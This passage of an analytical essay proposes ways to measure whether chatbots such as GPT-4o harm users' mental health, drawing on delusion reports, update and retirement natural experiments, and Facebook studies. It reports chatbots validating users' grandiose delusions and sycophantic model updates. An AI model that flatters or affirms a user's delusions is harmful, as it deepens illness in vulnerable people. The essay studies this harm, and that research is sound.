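Some evidence on outcomes exists, but it comes from people who volunteered it. The Human Line Project collected accounts of harm through a form on its website, and researchers at King's College London analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. About half came from the person affected and half from relatives, partners or others. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 126 accounts. Clinicians judged that 102 people had delusions, more often grandiose than persecutory, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs of 50 of them. The clinicians agreed only moderately about which accounts described a delusion.

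Only 86 accounts gave a month and year for when the harm began. Most of those dates fell in the second and third quarters of 2025, as one would expect if the April update had caused a surge in illness. The researchers mention the update as a possible explanation, but note that chatbot use was growing and that OpenAI also introduced memory across chats that April.

The update was in place for less than a week, so it cannot easily explain onsets spread over six months. It may have started some delusions that took months to develop, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, and people had reported strange conversations before the update. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails in March from people who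 said ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum, dates a rise in emotional engagement with the chatbot to May 2024, shortly after the first version of GPT-4o came out. If GPT-4o was responsible for the cluster, its ordinary behaviour over many months is a likelier cause than the update.

Growth in use does not explain the cluster by itself. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, so with a constant risk per user there should have been more onsets in the last quarter of 2025 than in the second. The missing later cases may be due to when the form was open, from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. Suppose that the risk never changed, that 100 people who would eventually report harm fell ill each quarter, and that each of them was equally likely to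 do so at any time in the following six months. The form would have collected roughly these numbers:

| When the harm began | People who fell ill | Reports collected |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 100 | 11 |
| April–June 2025 | 100 | 58 |
| July–September 2025 | 100 | 86 |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 42 |
| January–March 2026 | 100 | 3 |

In this example, 72% of the reports concern the second and third quarters, even though nothing unusual happened in either. Those who fell ill early in 2025 had mostly stopped thinking about reporting it by the time the form opened, and those who fell ill the following winter had not yet reported it. The real delays between illness and reporting are unknown, but any form open for six months will collect most of its cases from around that time.

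Press coverage could have made the peak sharper. News stories about delusional ChatGPT users began appearing in the spring of 2025. A woman whose husband had become obsessed with a chatbot might read one, recognise what was happening and later look for somewhere to report it. Someone harmed in 2024 would have had no such stories to read at the time, and might have put the episode down to stress. Readers may also date the start of an illness from the month they first had a name for it.

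If harm linked to other companies' chatbots clustered in the same months, an OpenAI update could not be the explanation. The accounts include too few dated cases involving other chatbots to settle this. Character.AI, the chatbot named most often after ChatGPT, appears in only 15 accounts, and fewer than half of all the accounts have a date.

### A design that could separate the explanations

OpenAI could separate the update from its rivals with records it would normally keep. It would count users who show signs of mania per 100,000 active users, so that growth in use could not produce an increase. It would search everyone's messages in the same way, so that nobody would have to read a news story and send in a form. And it would divide users by whether memory across chats was switched on. With invented figures for one week of each version, the results might be:

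| Users with signs of mania per 100,000 | Previous version | Updated version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Memory on | 70 | 88 | +18 |

The update adds 6 cases per 100,000 without memory and 18 with it, so memory triples the update's effect. If memory alone caused the cases, the update would change neither row. The gap of 10 between the rows under the previous version could reflect the kind of people who leave memory on. That gap cancels out if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the update. OpenAI suspects this kind of interaction. It has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

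Subtracting one week's count from the other's also removes much of the error that classifiers introduce. False alarms can make up most of a count of rare cases, but they cancel out if the classifier makes them at the same rate in both weeks. Missed cases still make the difference look smaller than it is. The method would fail if the new version changed how healthy people write, for example by encouraging them to describe ordinary plans in grand terms that the classifier mistakes for mania.

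News and exams could still affect the two weeks differently. The A/B test would avoid that problem because some users had the new version while others had the old one at the same time. OpenAI could compare what the two groups wrote in the following weeks and, with users' consent, their medical records. It could also withhold later updates from a random 1% of users for a month or two. It has instead promised an "alpha" phase in which interested users opt in to test a model early. Their comments may be useful, but volunteers differ from other users, so comparing the two groups would reintroduce confounding.

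Researchers would also have to grade both versions' replies to the same messages, because an update changes several things at once. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If graders scored each version for sycophancy without knowing which was which, researchers could check whether users did worse after the updates that increased it and better after those that reduced it. That pattern across five updates would be much less likely to be a coincidence than a change after one update, which could fall in a week that was hard for other reasons.

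### Facebook at American colleges

Economists have already applied this reasoning to social media. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages, requiring a college email address until it opened to the public in September 2006. The researchers found the dates it reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. Using more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey between 2000 and 2008, they compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

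Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and his co-authors calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

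The survey did not record whether a student used Facebook, so this is group-level data. This matters little because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, which makes the magnification factor only about 1.4. If the harm had fallen entirely on the other 15%, it would have averaged 0.57 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausible. Group data also have an advantage, because they include any harm to students without an account, who could have felt left out when their friends organised parties on Facebook.

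The weak point is the parallel trends assumption. Facebook reached selective universities first and community colleges later, and students at the selective universities already had worse mental health. Eckles shows that this initial gap was about as large as the estimated effect. He also notes that the result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes both the first and last groups of colleges to get Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with either the full effect or no effect.

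Braghieri and his co-authors replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students were at higher risk and had used Facebook for longer. Eckles answered that their higher risk is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's. Trends in the groups' mental health showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out some divergence. The researchers also compared students at the same college whose exposure differed in length because they had enrolled in different years. This comparison does not depend on parallel trends between colleges, and it also suggests that harm grew with exposure. On balance, the study is good but not conclusive evidence that early Facebook made students' mental health slightly worse.

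Identifying the feature responsible is harder. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. Part of their evidence is that the effect was larger among students who lived off campus and were more likely to miss social events. But the whole site arrived at once, so the design could not separate the effect of comparison from that of the site's other features. A chatbot update that changed only how readily the model agrees with people would give more direct evidence about the effect of that behaviour than Facebook's arrival could give about any single feature.

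### Facebook in 72 countries

A larger study came to a more reassuring conclusion. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023), in *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, combined Facebook's own counts of active users with Gallup surveys of nearly 950,000 people from 2008 to 2019. Countries with more daily users had higher life satisfaction, which the researchers themselves put down largely to differences such as wealth. They therefore also looked at changes within each country. For each additional percentage point of daily users, the results on a scale from 0 to 100 were:

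| Outcome | Between countries | Within a country over time |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | +0.42 (0.32 to 0.52) | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Negative experiences | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.00) |
| Positive experiences | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |

The association between Facebook use and life satisfaction nearly disappears when each country is compared with itself over time, so comparing different countries would have been badly misleading. Vuorre and Przybylski found no evidence of widespread psychological harm, but they say their results do not rule out causal effects in either direction.

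Aggregation adds little confounding here. Among people under 35, average daily use rose from 4% to 70%, and comparing the first year with the last gives a magnification factor of only about 2. The difficulty is that Facebook spread gradually over eleven years, while smartphones also spread and economies recovered from a financial crisis. Adjusting for a straight-line trend removes only the influences that changed steadily. The colleges received Facebook suddenly and on different dates, so other influences could have produced the result only if they changed on the same schedule. Even when exposure is nearly uniform, aggregate data are informative about causes only if the exposure changed abruptly or at staggered times.

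In a published commentary, *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, Sigaud and colleagues also object that the study blends teenagers with adults and that Facebook chose the age bands and the 72 countries. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reply in *Where Science Meets Discourse* that their original paper disclosed these limits and that they never set out to study teenage girls or estimate effects. They add that they found a similar pattern in data from outside the industry.

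People cite the study as if it showed that Facebook is safe for teenagers, which it did not claim to do. Its youngest group is aged 15 to 34, and about 15% of that group are aged 15 to 17. If Facebook had raised negative experiences by 2 points among those teenagers and had no effect on anyone else, the group's average would have risen by only 0.3 points. A similar study of chatbots in 72 countries could miss harm to vulnerable users in the same way.

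### Retirements, outages and age limits

OpenAI created another natural experiment when it replaced GPT-4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o and called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". The paper's researchers knew of no published study that had tested the claims behind the protest.

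Existing studies mostly describe users' reactions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts about the removal of GPT-4o. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and many described losing a trusted colleague. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries. They argue that current safety tests overlook the disruption that follows updates. These studies show that changing a model can upset people who rely on it, but they lack the outcome measures and comparison groups needed to show how common or serious the effects are.

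*Large Language Lovers* (2026) comes closer to the designs described here, using an interrupted time series to track what people with AI companions discussed on Reddit before and after GPT-5's release. Posts about model changes jumped by 0.85 standard deviations, while posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69, and talk about relationship experiences declined afterwards. None of these figures measures anyone's health, though the jump in posts about model changes does show that users noticed the switch. The other changes are harder to interpret. If the researchers measured each topic as a share of all posts, a burst of complaints would reduce the share of creative posts even if people shared as much creative work as before.

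A study of health around the same date would be hard to interpret because OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after the backlash. Exposure was no longer uniform, and the people most attached to the old model were probably the most likely to go back to it. People could prepare for the final retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) lists an OpenAI notice dated 29 January 2026, about two weeks before a second notice on 13 February. Some users may have been distressed before the model disappeared, which would raise the baseline and make the effect look smaller.

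Removing a model also isn't simply the reverse of introducing it. If distress rose after GPT-4o disappeared, the model might have been helping people, or it might have made them dependent, so that losing it was distressing, as withdrawal from a drug can be. To tell which, researchers would have to follow users for months and see whether they ended up better or worse than before.

Outages come without warning, and users cannot choose to avoid them. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, treats the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment, but its evidence is Reddit discussions, in which users described emotional as well as practical reliance. Researchers could instead compare calls to crisis lines during an outage with calls at the same hours in other weeks. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because people might be calling after losing a source of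 comfort, or because the chatbot was no longer keeping them from talking to a trained counsellor. An outage of a few hours is also too short to undo months of lost sleep or strained friendships, so an unchanged number of calls would not rule out lasting harm.

An age limit would last longer than an outage. If a company barred under-18s from its chatbot, researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the rule. The two groups differ in other ways, since many people leave school at 18, but subtracting the gap that existed before the rule would remove lasting differences like this. Evasion would be harder to correct for. Suppose that 40% of 17-year-olds used the chatbot, that using it added 2 percentage points to their risk of severe distress, and that half of those users lied about their age to keep their accounts. The rule would then reduce use by only 20 points,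 and severe distress among all 17-year-olds by 0.4 points. Researchers who overlooked the evasion would assume that use had fallen by 40 points, and would estimate the added risk to each user at 1 point, half its true size.
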